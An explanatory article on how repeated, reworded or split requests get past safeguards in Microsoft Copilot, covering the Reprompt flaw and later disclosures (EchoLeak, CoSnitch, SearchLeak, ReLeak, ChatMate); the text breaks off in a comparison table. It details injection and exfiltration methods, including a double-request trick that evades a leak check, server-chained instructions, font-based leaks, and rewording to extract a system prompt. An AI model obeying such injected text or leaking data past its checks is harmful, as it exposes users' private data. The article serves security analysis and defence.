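# How repeated requests get past the safeguards of Microsoft Copilot and similar assistants

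## Copilot-style assistants and where their safeguards act

Microsoft Copilot is a family of AI assistants that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user types a request and the assistant answers it, often after searching a mailbox, reading a document or opening a web page. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer similar services. These assistants can read private data and send requests to external systems, so their developers add safeguards. A safeguard is any mechanism for stopping a harmful action, whether the model's own refusal or a check by separate software.

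A safeguard can block an action once but allow it later, when the request is repeated, reworded or split into smaller pieces. *Reprompt*, a disclosure by the data-security company Varonis, documents a case in the consumer version of Copilot, where the protection against data leaks covered only the first web request. Whether this can happen depends on how many steps the assistant takes between a user's message and its reply, and at which of those steps the safeguard runs.

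### From one message to many steps

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, including any actions the assistant takes in between. The software that manages the turn, which Microsoft calls the orchestrator, passes text between the user, the model and the tools.

Microsoft's overview of the orchestrator gives the example of an employee asking which support tickets are currently theirs. Copilot first runs security and "responsible AI" checks on the question, and ends the interaction if it fails any. The orchestrator then adds the conversation so far and relevant work data, and sends everything to the model. If the model needs more information, the orchestrator searches the available functions for up to five whose names or descriptions match the question, and sends the model a new prompt that includes them. The model only outputs text, which names one function and the values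 to fill in. Another component turns that text into a request and sends it to the ticket system. Actions that the assistant takes outside the chat, such as sending this request, searching a mailbox, or opening a web address, are called tool calls.

The orchestrator adds the tool call's result to the accumulated text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final response. Copilot checks that response against Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines, then displays it.

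One turn can therefore contain several model outputs and several tool calls. Microsoft's overview describes checks on the question before the loop starts and on the answer after it ends, but mentions none on the tool calls in between. The overview is weak evidence about the product, because its purpose is to help developers get their functions selected. On its Copilot security page, Microsoft says that classifiers detect and block injected instructions "at multiple layers". Neither page specifies which tool calls are checked.

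### Why a document can act as an instruction

Before the model answers a prompt, the application supplies it with related sources, such as the email a user is asking about. Microsoft calls this step grounding. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that the application joins this external text to the user's instruction and passes the combined text to the model. The model also receives the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, as text. Nothing in this input forces the model to treat one part as a command and another as source material, so it has to infer the difference from the wording and layout, and it can infer wrongly.

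Prompt injection exploits that. In the narrow sense, prompt injection is text from someone other than the user that an assistant treats as an instruction. It is indirect when the text sits in content that the assistant reads, such as an email, a document or a web page. The attacker can hide the text from human readers, for instance as white letters on a white background, but Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can carry an injection. Tool output can carry one too, so hostile text may enter in the middle of a turn, after the check on the user's question has finished.

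Microsoft uses the term more broadly to include direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. In a post on its Defender security product, Microsoft calls direct attacks UPIA (user prompt injection attack) and indirect ones XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack). Some attacks don't fit neatly under either label. For example, a link can insert an outsider's prompt into the assistant's input field, which is meant for the user's own words.

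### What the two Copilots can reach

How much data an attacker can steal through an injection depends on which Copilot it reaches. Copilot Personal, the consumer version, starts with access to the user's conversations and, as Search Engine Journal reported, a long-term memory of details and preferences from earlier ones. Users can also connect it to OneDrive, Outlook.com, Google Drive, Gmail, and Google's calendar and contacts, according to Microsoft's support pages. They must first authorise each service, selecting the account and which data Copilot may access. Copilot can then retrieve that data in response to their queries until they switch the connector off.

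Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, needs no such linking to reach an organisation's own data. According to Microsoft's description of its architecture, it reads emails, chats and documents through Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data, and can read only those that the signed-in user has permission to open. The same limit applies to an attacker who injects instructions into that user's session, but a finance director or a senior lawyer may have permission to open most of what an attacker would want.

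The product names make this boundary unclear. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat sounds like the workplace product, but Microsoft says its users cannot call up organisational files, emails or chats as they can in Microsoft 365 Copilot. People may also use Copilot from a personal subscription on work files, but Microsoft says file access still follows the work account and the employer's policies. A flaw in one Copilot therefore does not prove that another has the same flaw. For example, Varonis states that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

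### One request and the safeguards along its way

An employee might ask Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the week's emails from suppliers, one of which was written by an attacker. That email contains an instruction to find a confidential figure and send it to an outside web address. The attacker is attempting data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls.

Microsoft may catch the email before Copilot reads it. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its mail-security service, would quarantine messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection. This feature is for customers on the more expensive plans. An administrator can also set a data-loss-prevention rule that bars Copilot from using external email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) finds the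 two complementary. Defender stops a message before it reaches the mailbox. The rule takes effect when Copilot tries to use a message, so it also covers mail that arrived before the administrator switched it on.

If the email reaches Copilot, a classifier next checks the incoming content for signs of injected instructions. Microsoft's classifier for developers, Prompt Shields, was trained on known injection techniques in several languages. According to Microsoft's developer platform documentation, it can scan both the user's input and the results returned by tools for hidden instructions. Scanning tool results matters for an assistant that fetches material while it is preparing a response. Microsoft also describes a companion technique, Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The application puts random delimiters around the text, inserts a special character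 throughout it, or encodes it, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it.

If the classifier misses the email, the model may still refuse, because its training and system prompt both discourage certain actions. Varonis found that Copilot Personal usually would not open a web address without being given a reason. This safeguard depends on a judgement the model makes afresh each time from the text it is given, including text the attacker wrote.

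If the model follows the instruction, it outputs a tool call, and a filter on outgoing web requests can inspect the request before it is sent. Microsoft describes one such step for web searches in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot usually sends a shortened query instead of the full prompt, and it removes identifiers of the user and the organisation before the query goes to Bing. But the filter cannot block everything private, because some questions require private information. Microsoft's guidance for administrators gives the example of a user who asks what public information exists about their manager. To answer, Copilot has to look up the manager's name in work data and include it in the search query. The filter therefore has to allow that name while still blocking the confidential figure.

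Data can also leave through the displayed answer. When an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it automatically, and the image's address can carry the stolen data to the attacker's server without a click. An ordinary link can do the same if the user clicks it. Copilot therefore cleans the output before displaying it. Microsoft says it blocked the image route after security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and then took similar steps against certain untrusted links. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on an attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot, treats link redaction and the content security policy (a list of sites from which the browser may load material) as barriers separate from the XPIA classifier.

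The last safeguard is the user's confirmation. Microsoft requires a person to initiate or approve privileged actions and actions that could change content or send it out. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to send it. This protects only the routes that the designers recognised as sending. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the victim of ReLeak, a set of three attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not have to approve anything, because the data left through channels such as image addresses and automatically generated documents. Confirmation also works only if the dialog accurately describes what the user is approving, and The Hacker News has reported on an attack that forges the dialog in a Copilot product for programmers.

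### What Microsoft's guarantees cover

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, system prompts and Spotlighting, make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. Deterministic defences, such as blocking an image address or denying access to a file, guarantee that a particular attack will fail even though the model behaves unpredictably. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible but acknowledges that detecting an injection deterministically remains an open research problem. It says it assumes that some injections will succeed and aims to limit the damage.

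The distinction between deterministic and probabilistic defences leaves out how much of the sequence a defence covers, which matters a great deal for repeated requests. A rule that always removes private data from an address is deterministic wherever it runs, but if it runs only on the first address, its guarantee doesn't cover the second. A probabilistic classifier that examines every tool call could protect better in that situation, even though it makes errors.

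Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends that developers monitor a multi-step plan for departures from the intended task and block risky combinations of tool calls. Both are sequence-level checks, which judge an action in light of earlier steps. The guidance also recommends information-flow control, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks actions that would send it where its label forbids. These recommendations do not establish that Copilot itself uses all of these measures.

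Microsoft describes Copilot's built-in protections as working at the "interaction level", and acknowledges in the same post that a determined attacker will keep adjusting a prompt after a failed attempt. To address this, Microsoft shows the attempts to an organisation's security team through Defender alerts that link them to a risky user, network address or session. The team can then disable the account. This helps against an attacker who needs many tries over hours or days, but much less against one whose second try follows within the same turn.

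### Four ways a blocked action can still happen

A hypothetical assistant illustrates how the failures differ. Its only rule is never to put the marker phrase "copper lantern" into a web address that it opens. The phrase is worthless, so breaking the rule harms nobody, and the web server's log shows whether the rule was broken.

A one-time check is a safeguard that runs at one point in a sequence but not when the same action recurs later. For example, a filter might check only the first address the assistant opens in each turn and delete the marker phrase from it. If the assistant opens the same address again before the turn ends, it sends the phrase intact. The filter can recognise the phrase, but the developer did not set it to run on the second tool call. Running it on every tool call would fix the fault.

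Without the filter, enforcement is left to the model. It may decline a user's request for the forbidden address, then comply when the user sends the identical request in a new conversation. This is an inconsistent refusal, meaning that the model refuses the same or an equivalent request on one attempt and accepts it on another. It happens partly because an LLM usually picks each next word with some randomness. A change of wording can also change the decision. Asking the model to decide every time does not solve the problem, because each new attempt is another chance for it to decide wrongly.

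In a reversed refusal, the model drops its refusal because of something said later in the conversation. For example, the assistant declines to use the marker phrase, and the user replies that the phrase is only test data and that the rule's owner has approved an exception. The assistant then apologises and opens the address, although the rule has not changed and it cannot verify the approval. The text the model received still included the earlier refusal, but the user's later argument had more influence on its response.

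A split action reaches the forbidden result through steps that are each allowed. For example, the assistant opens one address that contains "copper" and then another that contains "lantern". Neither address contains the marker phrase, but anyone who reads the server log can see both halves. A filter could check every tool call, classify each one correctly by its own standard, and still miss this. Only a safeguard that takes the first address into account when it checks the second can stop it. The assistant also cannot treat every multi-step request as suspect, because Microsoft itself advises developers to spread a workflow over several turns when it needs three or more different API actions (calls to outside software). Otherwise, some agents may stop responding.

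A one-time check and an inconsistent refusal can both produce a blocked attempt followed by a successful one, so telling them apart from outside takes repeated trials. If the phrase is always removed from the first address in a turn but always kept in the second, the position of the check explains the result. If first and second attempts succeed at random, the model's inconsistency is the more likely cause. To test a suspected reversal, the user instead puts the request and the persuasive argument together at the start of a new conversation. If the assistant complies at once, the argument may have worked simply as a better phrasing of the request, and the earlier refusal had little to do with it.

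## The Reprompt flaw in Copilot Personal

In January 2026, security researchers at Varonis described an attack they named Reprompt, which could take personal data from Copilot Personal with one click. The victim, already signed in, clicked a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site. Copilot then sent details about the victim to a server that the researchers controlled.

Reprompt had three parts. The link supplied a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. The prompt told Copilot to carry out each task twice, because the safeguard against data leaks covered only the first web request. The researchers' server then replied to Copilot's requests with further instructions, which Copilot also followed.

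### A link that supplied the prompt

Several AI services let a web address carry text for the assistant's input field. Developers and users rely on this to automate common questions. Copilot Personal ran the text as soon as the page loaded, without waiting for the user to press enter. Varonis credits two other security companies, Tenable and LayerX, with earlier research on this feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

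The attacker needed no password because the prompt ran in the victim's existing session. The attack also didn't depend on a plugin or connected service, since it used the conversations and memory that Copilot already had.

The Hacker News traces Reprompt to the weakness that makes prompt injection possible in general. That explains why Copilot followed the instructions in the link, but not how the data got out. Copilot also had safeguards on what it would send to an outside address, and these stopped the researchers' first attempt.

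### The two safeguards on web requests

In that first attempt, the researchers asked Copilot to insert the current username into a web address on their server and open it. If this had worked, they could have read the name in the server's records. Varonis attributes the failure to two safeguards.

One safeguard was that Copilot tended not to open a web address without a valid reason. The researchers persuaded it to open one by embedding the address in a harmless-looking task and asking for help with the task.

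The other safeguard was a leak check, which could review and alter sensitive data when Copilot opened an address. A good pretext did not help, because Copilot could accept the reason for the request and still remove the username from it. To get past the check, the researchers told Copilot to do each task twice and presented the repetition as a way to catch mistakes. People often ask for work to be double-checked, so a filter that looks for hostile wording would be unlikely to flag such an instruction.

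### The marker-phrase test

To demonstrate the gap, the researchers asked Copilot to twice open an address containing a made-up secret phrase. The safeguard removed the phrase from the address on the first request, but on the second, Copilot sent the address with the phrase intact.

The leak check detected sensitive data in the address on Copilot's first web request, but missed the same data in the same address moments later. According to Varonis, the check ran only on the first request.

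The result would be stronger if Varonis had said how often it occurred. If a safeguard removed the phrase from half of all requests at random, one pair of requests in four would show a removal followed by a leak, and the reverse order would be just as common. Twenty pairs in which the removal always came first would all but rule out random removal as the explanation.

Varonis does not report the number of trials or a success rate. It describes the gap as behaviour that the researchers observed and then built the attack on, which suggests that they saw it more than once, but it says only that later requests "appear to bypass this protection". It also does not identify the model version behind Copilot at the time, or report whether the leak check became active again when the user sent a new message. If it did, the gap would have been much narrower than if the check ran once per conversation.

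Varonis also sells data-security products, and its post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, so it has a motive to make the attack sound alarming. It warns, for example, that attackers could steal users' "darkest secrets". The marker-phrase result is less open to this doubt because it is a specific claim about Microsoft's product that Microsoft could check. However, there is little outside confirmation. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* both rely on Varonis's findings and describe no tests of their own.

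### First web request or first prompt

Varonis describes the scope of the leak check in different ways. In its detailed account, it specifies the first web request. In its summary of the attack, it shortens this to the "initial request", and in its advice to vendors, it warns against safeguards that cover only the initial prompt. Malwarebytes, SecurityWeek and The Hacker News all repeat "initial request", which a reader could easily take to mean the first message that Copilot receives.

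The marker-phrase test helps to decide between the two readings. As Varonis describes the test, a single prompt asked for both web requests. A check tied to the first prompt would cover everything Copilot did in response to it, so it should have removed the phrase both times. The check removed the phrase only once, which fits a check tied to the first web request.

SecurityWeek also blurs this when it reports that an attacker could bypass the protections by "supplying each request multiple times", which sounds like sending Copilot the same message repeatedly. In Varonis's account, the attacker supplied one prompt, and the repetition happened while Copilot was processing it. This matters for defenders because a system that checks for repeated user messages would have found only one.

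Varonis suggests that checking only the first request was "likely a performance-driven decision". This is plausible, since checking every request would take more time and computing power. But Varonis was guessing about a design it could not see, and Microsoft is not known to have confirmed the explanation. The developers may equally have assumed that one prompt would lead to one web request, or meant to check later requests and made a mistake in the code.

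### Why this was not a change of mind

Press accounts often attribute Reprompt to a gullible model. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026) reports that Varonis worded its prompt so that it "convinced the AI" to open the address, but does not mention that the leak check stopped after one request. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions that limit, but opens by blaming an AI that was too eager to follow instructions.

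Both descriptions fit the pretext, which persuaded Copilot to open an address it would normally have declined, but they do not fit what happened to the marker phrase. This was not a reversed refusal, because nobody said anything between the two requests. The prompt already contained the instruction to do the task twice before Copilot made the first request. The second request differed from the first only in its position in the sequence, and carried no new argument, claim of authority or change of wording.

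Training a model to resist persuasion might have defeated the pretext, but the second request would still have had no leak check. Running the check on every request would have protected the username even if the pretext had succeeded.

Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, writes that Copilot's protections appeared "strongest on the first attempt" and that the second request could "sometimes" succeed after Copilot had blocked or filtered the first. This describes a safeguard that weakens or works unevenly, which would be closer to an inconsistent refusal. Varonis instead reports that the leak check applied only to the first request, and that the second attempt in its test "worked flawlessly". Underhill may have been careful not to promise that the trick always worked, which is reasonable because Varonis published no success rate, but his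 wording is not a measurement.

### Further instructions from a server

According to Varonis, asking for everything twice still left the whole request in the link's prompt, where a user could see what data the attacker wanted, and each prompt could extract only one item. The researchers solved both problems by moving most of the instructions to their server.

The link's prompt told Copilot to open an address on that server and follow the instructions in the reply. The reply requested a piece of information and told Copilot to put it into the next address. When Copilot opened that address, the server received the information and sent back another instruction. In the stages that Varonis lists, the server requested in turn the user's time, their location, everything Copilot had learned about them, and a summary of their last conversation. A real attacker could choose each request based on the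 previous answers. Varonis gives the example of a server that detects the victim's industry and then requests more sensitive information.

Each reply was an indirect prompt injection. Anyone inspecting the link would have found only the first instruction, because the server had not yet sent the others. Varonis says monitoring software on the user's device would also have missed the later instructions, because the leak took place between Copilot and the server and the user's prompt did not reveal it.

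The prompt that Varonis published for the chain contains no instruction to do everything twice. If the leak check covered only the first web request, there was little need for one. The check might have removed the username from the opening request, but it would not have covered any later request. Varonis does not draw this connection itself, and the published prompt may not be the full version that the researchers used.

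That prompt did contain an instruction to start again from the beginning if Copilot was blocked. Copilot therefore had several chances to misjudge the request, regardless of the gap in the leak check. A successful run of the whole chain could mean that the pretext worked on a later try, that the leak check had stopped running, or both. The marker-phrase test is better evidence for the one-time check because it mostly avoids this ambiguity.

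Closing the Copilot tab did not end the attack. Varonis says the session stayed valid, so the exchange with the server could continue in the background. Varonis does not say how long an exchange lasted or what eventually stopped it, so TechRepublic's description of it as "a conversation that never ends" goes further than the evidence.

Varonis's claim that there was "no limit" to the amount or type of data also needs qualifying, because Copilot could send only what it could reach or remember. That might still be a great deal for someone who had discussed an illness or a legal dispute with it. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* lists file access history among the data the attack could take, and Varonis gives a question about the day's files as an example of what an attacker might ask. But none of the stages Varonis describes includes a request for files,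 so its post supports the claims about location and conversations better than the claim about file access history.

### Disclosure and fix

Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, according to HotHardware's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*. The fix came 135 days after the report, on Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases most of its security updates. Varonis published its findings the next day, in a post by its researcher Dolev Taler. Malwarebytes reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

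Some later notes wrongly date the disclosure to March 2026, probably because the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, republished Varonis's post on 30 March. The republished text keeps Varonis's statement that Microsoft had patched the issue "as of today's date", so readers who don't know the post is older will put the fix in the wrong month. The same statement may explain why Underhill describes the patch as in place "as of Jan. 14", a day after Microsoft released it. Varonis's page now shows a date in June 2026, when the company added a note about SearchLeak, a similar attack on a workplace version of Copilot.

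Microsoft has not publicly explained how it closed the gap, and Varonis gives no details of the fix. A Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the company had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was working on further measures against similar techniques. The spokesperson did not confirm that the leak check had covered only one request.

Several changes would match the statement. Microsoft could have extended the leak check to every web request, which would remove the fault that the marker-phrase test exposed. It could have required the user's approval before Copilot ran a link's prompt, which would block this route into Copilot, but an injection that arrived by another route could still exploit a leak check that ran only once. Or it could have trained a classifier to recognise prompts like the ones Varonis sent, in which case a new wording might get through.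 Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a later one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, but does not show which of these changes Microsoft made to stop the first.

It is also unclear whether users had to do anything. Malwarebytes and TechRepublic both advise installing the January Windows updates, which suggests that at least part of the fix had to be installed on users' devices. Windows Central says that the flaw no longer poses any risk, and it mentions no update. Microsoft's statement to SecurityWeek does not address this.

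### Which users were exposed

Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, which Microsoft builds into Windows and its Edge browser. Varonis does not explain why Microsoft 365 Copilot was unaffected.

BeyondMachines' advisory on the Varonis report credits additional controls with protecting the workplace product: audit records, data-loss-prevention rules that apply across the organisation, and restrictions set by administrators. Malwarebytes makes a more modest claim, listing the same controls as reasons to prefer Microsoft 365 Copilot for work data. Auditing records an action but does not prevent it. A data-loss-prevention rule can block a leak, but only if it covers the route the data takes and recognises the data as sensitive. These rules typically look for things like card numbers and health records, so they might miss a username or a holiday plan. The workplace product may not have run prompts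 from links in the same way, or may have checked every web request, but neither BeyondMachines nor Malwarebytes presents evidence to settle this.

Varonis also claims that Reprompt "bypasses enterprise security controls entirely", which seems to conflict with its statement that enterprise customers were safe. Both can be true if the claim is about employees who use Copilot Personal at work. An employee could open the consumer assistant on a company laptop, where the organisation's rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot would not apply to it and the laptop's security software would not detect the server's instructions. Malwarebytes mentions reports that Microsoft was testing a policy to let administrators uninstall Copilot from the devices they manage, which would deal with this exposure more directly than any rule inside Microsoft 365 Copilot.

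### What Varonis recommends

Varonis's main advice to vendors is to make safeguards persist "across repeated actions, follow-up requests, and regenerated outputs". A leak check that followed this advice would have examined the second request for the marker phrase and each address in the server's chain. Security engineers have long called the general form of this rule complete mediation.

Varonis also tells vendors to treat links and other outside input as untrusted throughout the process, not only on arrival. For Reprompt, Copilot would have to keep track of the fact that the prompt came from a link, even after it had begun to act on it, and limit what such a prompt could make it send out. Finally, Varonis asks vendors to plan as though the assistant were an insider with trusted access, by giving it only the permissions it needs, keeping records of what it does, and looking for unusual behaviour.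 These measures would reduce the damage from an attack that the leak check failed to stop.

Some of the advice to organisations and users fits the attack less well. Underhill recommends shorter session timeouts and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to break into an account, but Reprompt used a session the victim had already signed in to. A shorter timeout might have helped by ending that session sooner.

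Varonis tells Copilot Personal users to read any pre-filled prompt before running it, but in Reprompt the prompt ran when the page loaded, before the victim could read it. Varonis's warning to click only on trusted links is more useful, provided that users judge a link by who sent it, because the address itself belonged to Microsoft. Dor Yardeni, Varonis's director of security research, made that point to The Hacker News and added that people should avoid telling the assistant anything that someone could use to extort them. That precaution helps even if users don't spot the attack, but it limits what they can use the assistant for.

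## Other Copilot flaws in which a later step went unchecked

Reprompt worked because Copilot's leak check ran on the first web request but not on the second. Researchers have disclosed several other ways to take data out of Copilot or tamper with its work. In these cases too, a safeguard checked one step and the harm came from another that it did not check. Most of these attacks did not require repeating a request, but two cases are directly relevant to repeated requests. In CoSnitch, researchers kept rewording their questions, and in attacks that Johann Rehberger demonstrated, Copilot postponed an action to a later turn.

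### EchoLeak and its four barriers

The same pattern appeared before Reprompt in EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker's email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) calls it "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything. The security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs described the flaw in June.

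Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the attack passed four barriers in turn. The classifier for injected instructions let the email through because the researchers had worded it as if it were meant for its human recipient. Two filters, which removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, missed another way of writing them. The last barrier was the browser's list of approved sites, so the researchers looked for a route through those sites, particularly SharePoint and Teams.

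Each barrier checked one feature of one step, such as the wording of the email or the notation of a link. The answer was dangerous because an outsider's email had caused Copilot to retrieve private data, and no barrier checked for that. Aim Labs called this kind of retrieval an "LLM scope violation", and it recurs in most of the later cases.

### Asking again in other words

Varonis published CoSnitch in August 2026. Its researchers first asked Copilot Personal how to make a prompt run without any action by the user. Copilot replied that prompts do not work that way, because the user has to intend them. The researchers then asked about the reasons, and made each question look like a natural follow-up. They asked how Copilot's web addresses are structured and what happens when a page loads with text already in the input field.

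Copilot revealed a little more of the design with each answer. While explaining why the idea would fail, it named an undocumented link setting, described how the setting used to behave, and listed the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers built a link with that setting, and the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

If there was a safeguard here, it was Copilot's choice of whether to discuss its own protections, which it made one question at a time without considering how much it had already disclosed. This makes CoSnitch closest to a split action, with information as the forbidden result, although Varonis does not establish that Microsoft had forbidden Copilot to discuss the setting. It was not a reversed refusal, because Copilot gave the researchers what they needed while still insisting that their plan could not work. Their success owed more to the detail in Copilot's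 explanations than to persuasion, although TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* calls the assistant gullible.

Language models also invent details about their own software, so the setting was only a lead until the researchers tried it. Varonis does not report how many questions the researchers asked or how many other leads were false.

The repeated questions were used only to find the flaw. Exploiting it took one click from a victim. In tests, Varonis had Copilot read a connected Gmail account and send the latest sender's address to an outside server. Copilot also retrieved the text of an email containing a password. The published prompt for obtaining the sender's address contains no instruction to do anything twice, unlike the marker-phrase test in Reprompt. The leak check may not have treated a sender's address as sensitive, or Microsoft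 may have changed the check by then. For larger amounts of data, the researchers recommended encoding the text so that a filter searching for passwords would not recognise them.

CoSnitch also exposed a one-time check that Microsoft deliberately built in. Once a user has approved a connection to Gmail, Copilot treats any request to search the account as the user's own, which the link's prompt exploited.

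Two other disclosures give plainer examples of Copilot refusing a request in one form and accepting it in another. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 write-up of a conference talk, Rehberger recalls that he once obtained Copilot's system prompt by asking for it in German. When he tried again before the talk, Copilot refused. It also refused to list its tools, but when he then asked it to write their names into a structured document, it did.

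*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes the other example. Microsoft 365 Copilot can write code to analyse a spreadsheet or produce a chart, and it runs that code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Copilot declined to run code that listed the programs running in the sandbox, but ran the same code when the researchers concealed it in a harmless-looking task. Lahav explains that the safety layer judged intent from the code it could see. In "rare cases", Copilot unpacked the hidden code, inspected it and declined to run it. Its refusals were therefore inconsistent, because they depended on the wording and could also differ between attempts with the same trick.

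### Postponing an action to a later turn

Rehberger used a method he calls delayed tool invocation, in which the attacker plants an instruction for Copilot to carry out later, when the user says something that triggers it. In his main demonstration, the instruction was in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, Copilot returned an ordinary one that ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. If the user answered either yes or no, Copilot saved the attacker's instruction to its long-term memory.

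The harmful tool call therefore came in a turn that began with the user's own words. A safeguard that checked only the latest message would have examined nothing but the user's polite answer to a question. To detect the danger, it would have had to connect that answer to the question, and the question to the document. Running the same check on every tool call would have fixed the gap in Reprompt, but it would not help here if each check ignored the earlier turns.

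According to Embrace The Red, postponing the action sometimes defeats controls that require evidence of the user's intent. With Copilot, Rehberger did this mainly to get around guardrails and make the attack more reliable. Attackers often also have the model repeat the planted instruction in its answer, which makes the model more likely to act on it later.

The memory then delayed the harm a second time. Under the saved instruction, Copilot would put any password or code the user later shared into a font's address and display a preview that used the font. In a new conversation, the browser fetched the font, which sent the secret to Rehberger's server. The malicious document was no longer involved, so a scan of that conversation's attachments would have found nothing.

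This last step also depended on a gap in coverage, since the preview removed images that pointed to outside servers but let fonts trigger web requests. The browser's list of approved sites was looser for fonts than for images, and it differed between the applications that included Copilot. Rehberger used fonts to leak an email from desktop Word and demonstrated similar leaks in the online versions of Word and Excel.

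He also tried the method on the consumer Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. When a user answered "yes" after a summary, Copilot opened a web address containing the facts it had stored about them.

Rehberger found the delayed attack more reliable, but he does not report how often the same instruction worked with and without the delay, so the size of the advantage is unknown. In another of his demonstrations, a plain instruction in a document seems to have been enough to store a false memory.

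### Checks that ran too late or in the wrong place

The flaw in SearchLeak was the timing of the safeguard. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes an attack on the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in Reprompt, the victim clicked a link that supplied a prompt. The researchers were surprised that this worked in the enterprise product. Their result weakens the explanation that the enterprise product was immune to Reprompt because it never ran prompts from links.

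Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that Microsoft knew an answer might contain code that a browser would act on. Copilot therefore converted such code into plain text, but only after it had finished writing the answer. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, found an image address, and sent a request to that address, so the data left before the conversion ran.

Another safeguard let the browser load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. But Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was approved, and one of its functions fetched images from any address a user supplied. The list allowed the browser's request to Bing but did not restrict Bing's own request to the attacker's server.

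Taler describes a prompt that sent out an email's title, which might contain a login code. Taler also warns about meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans. Copilot could reach such files, but the attack Taler describes in detail takes only a title.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026, in which the final step was even further from Copilot's checks. The work came from Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak. In each chain, an email carried the instructions, and Microsoft's protections against indirect prompt injection did not stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

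Other Microsoft services completed the transfer in two of the chains. In one, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and Bing fetched it. In the other, Copilot created a file with a link that contained the information. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot saved this file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background services followed the link, even after the chat had ended. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A check on Copilot's web requests would have missed this transfer, because Copilot had only written a document.

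In the third chain, Copilot ran code that sent the data from its sandbox to an outside server without using another service, although Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as cut off from the network.

### Instructions that kept arriving

The ChatMate attack began with a document that a user gave to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden text in the document caused Copilot to run code, which escaped from the sandbox and opened a two-way connection to the attacker. The sandbox had no internet access, but the machine running it did, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese news report on a briefing by the security company Rubrik.

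The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot and read the full answers. In a demonstration lasting about 35 seconds, the attacker asked for the contents of documents containing passwords and for summaries of private meetings. The victim's screen showed only a harmless answer about the uploaded document.

A check on that document would have had one chance to stop the attack. If the check failed, the attacker could send any number of further prompts that were not in the document. Reprompt's server had also sent new instructions after each reply. Lahav acknowledges that the two methods are closely related, but calls ChatMate the first publicly documented case of "remote prompt execution" because a person typed the prompts and received complete answers. The claim to be first depends on that narrow distinction. ChatMate's route is more clearly new, since it broke out of the sandbox,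 while Reprompt used Copilot's ordinary ability to open web addresses.

An attacker with such a connection could also reword any request that Copilot refused, without the victim noticing. The published descriptions of the demonstration do not mention a refusal, so they do not show whether this would have worked.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the dates and CVE numbers for the cases from Reprompt's publication onwards. A CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued security flaw. The dates for ChatMate come from HeadTopics, those for ReLeak come from Punto Informatico and Infosecurity Magazine, and the CVE number for CoSnitch comes from TechRadar.

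| Case and affected product | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed | CVE number | What the researchers demonstrated | What went unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | CVE-2026-24301 | A link made Copilot send data from a connected mailbox to an outside server; a web page altered its memory | How much Copilot had disclosed across its answers; who was behind a later mailbox search |
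| Rehberger's postponed actions, Microsoft 365 Copilot and consumer Copilot | From October 2025 | Memory flaws in December 2025; main data leak on 5 March 2026 | CVE-2026-24299 | A document planted a lasting instruction that later leaked secrets | The link between a user's reply and an earlier document |
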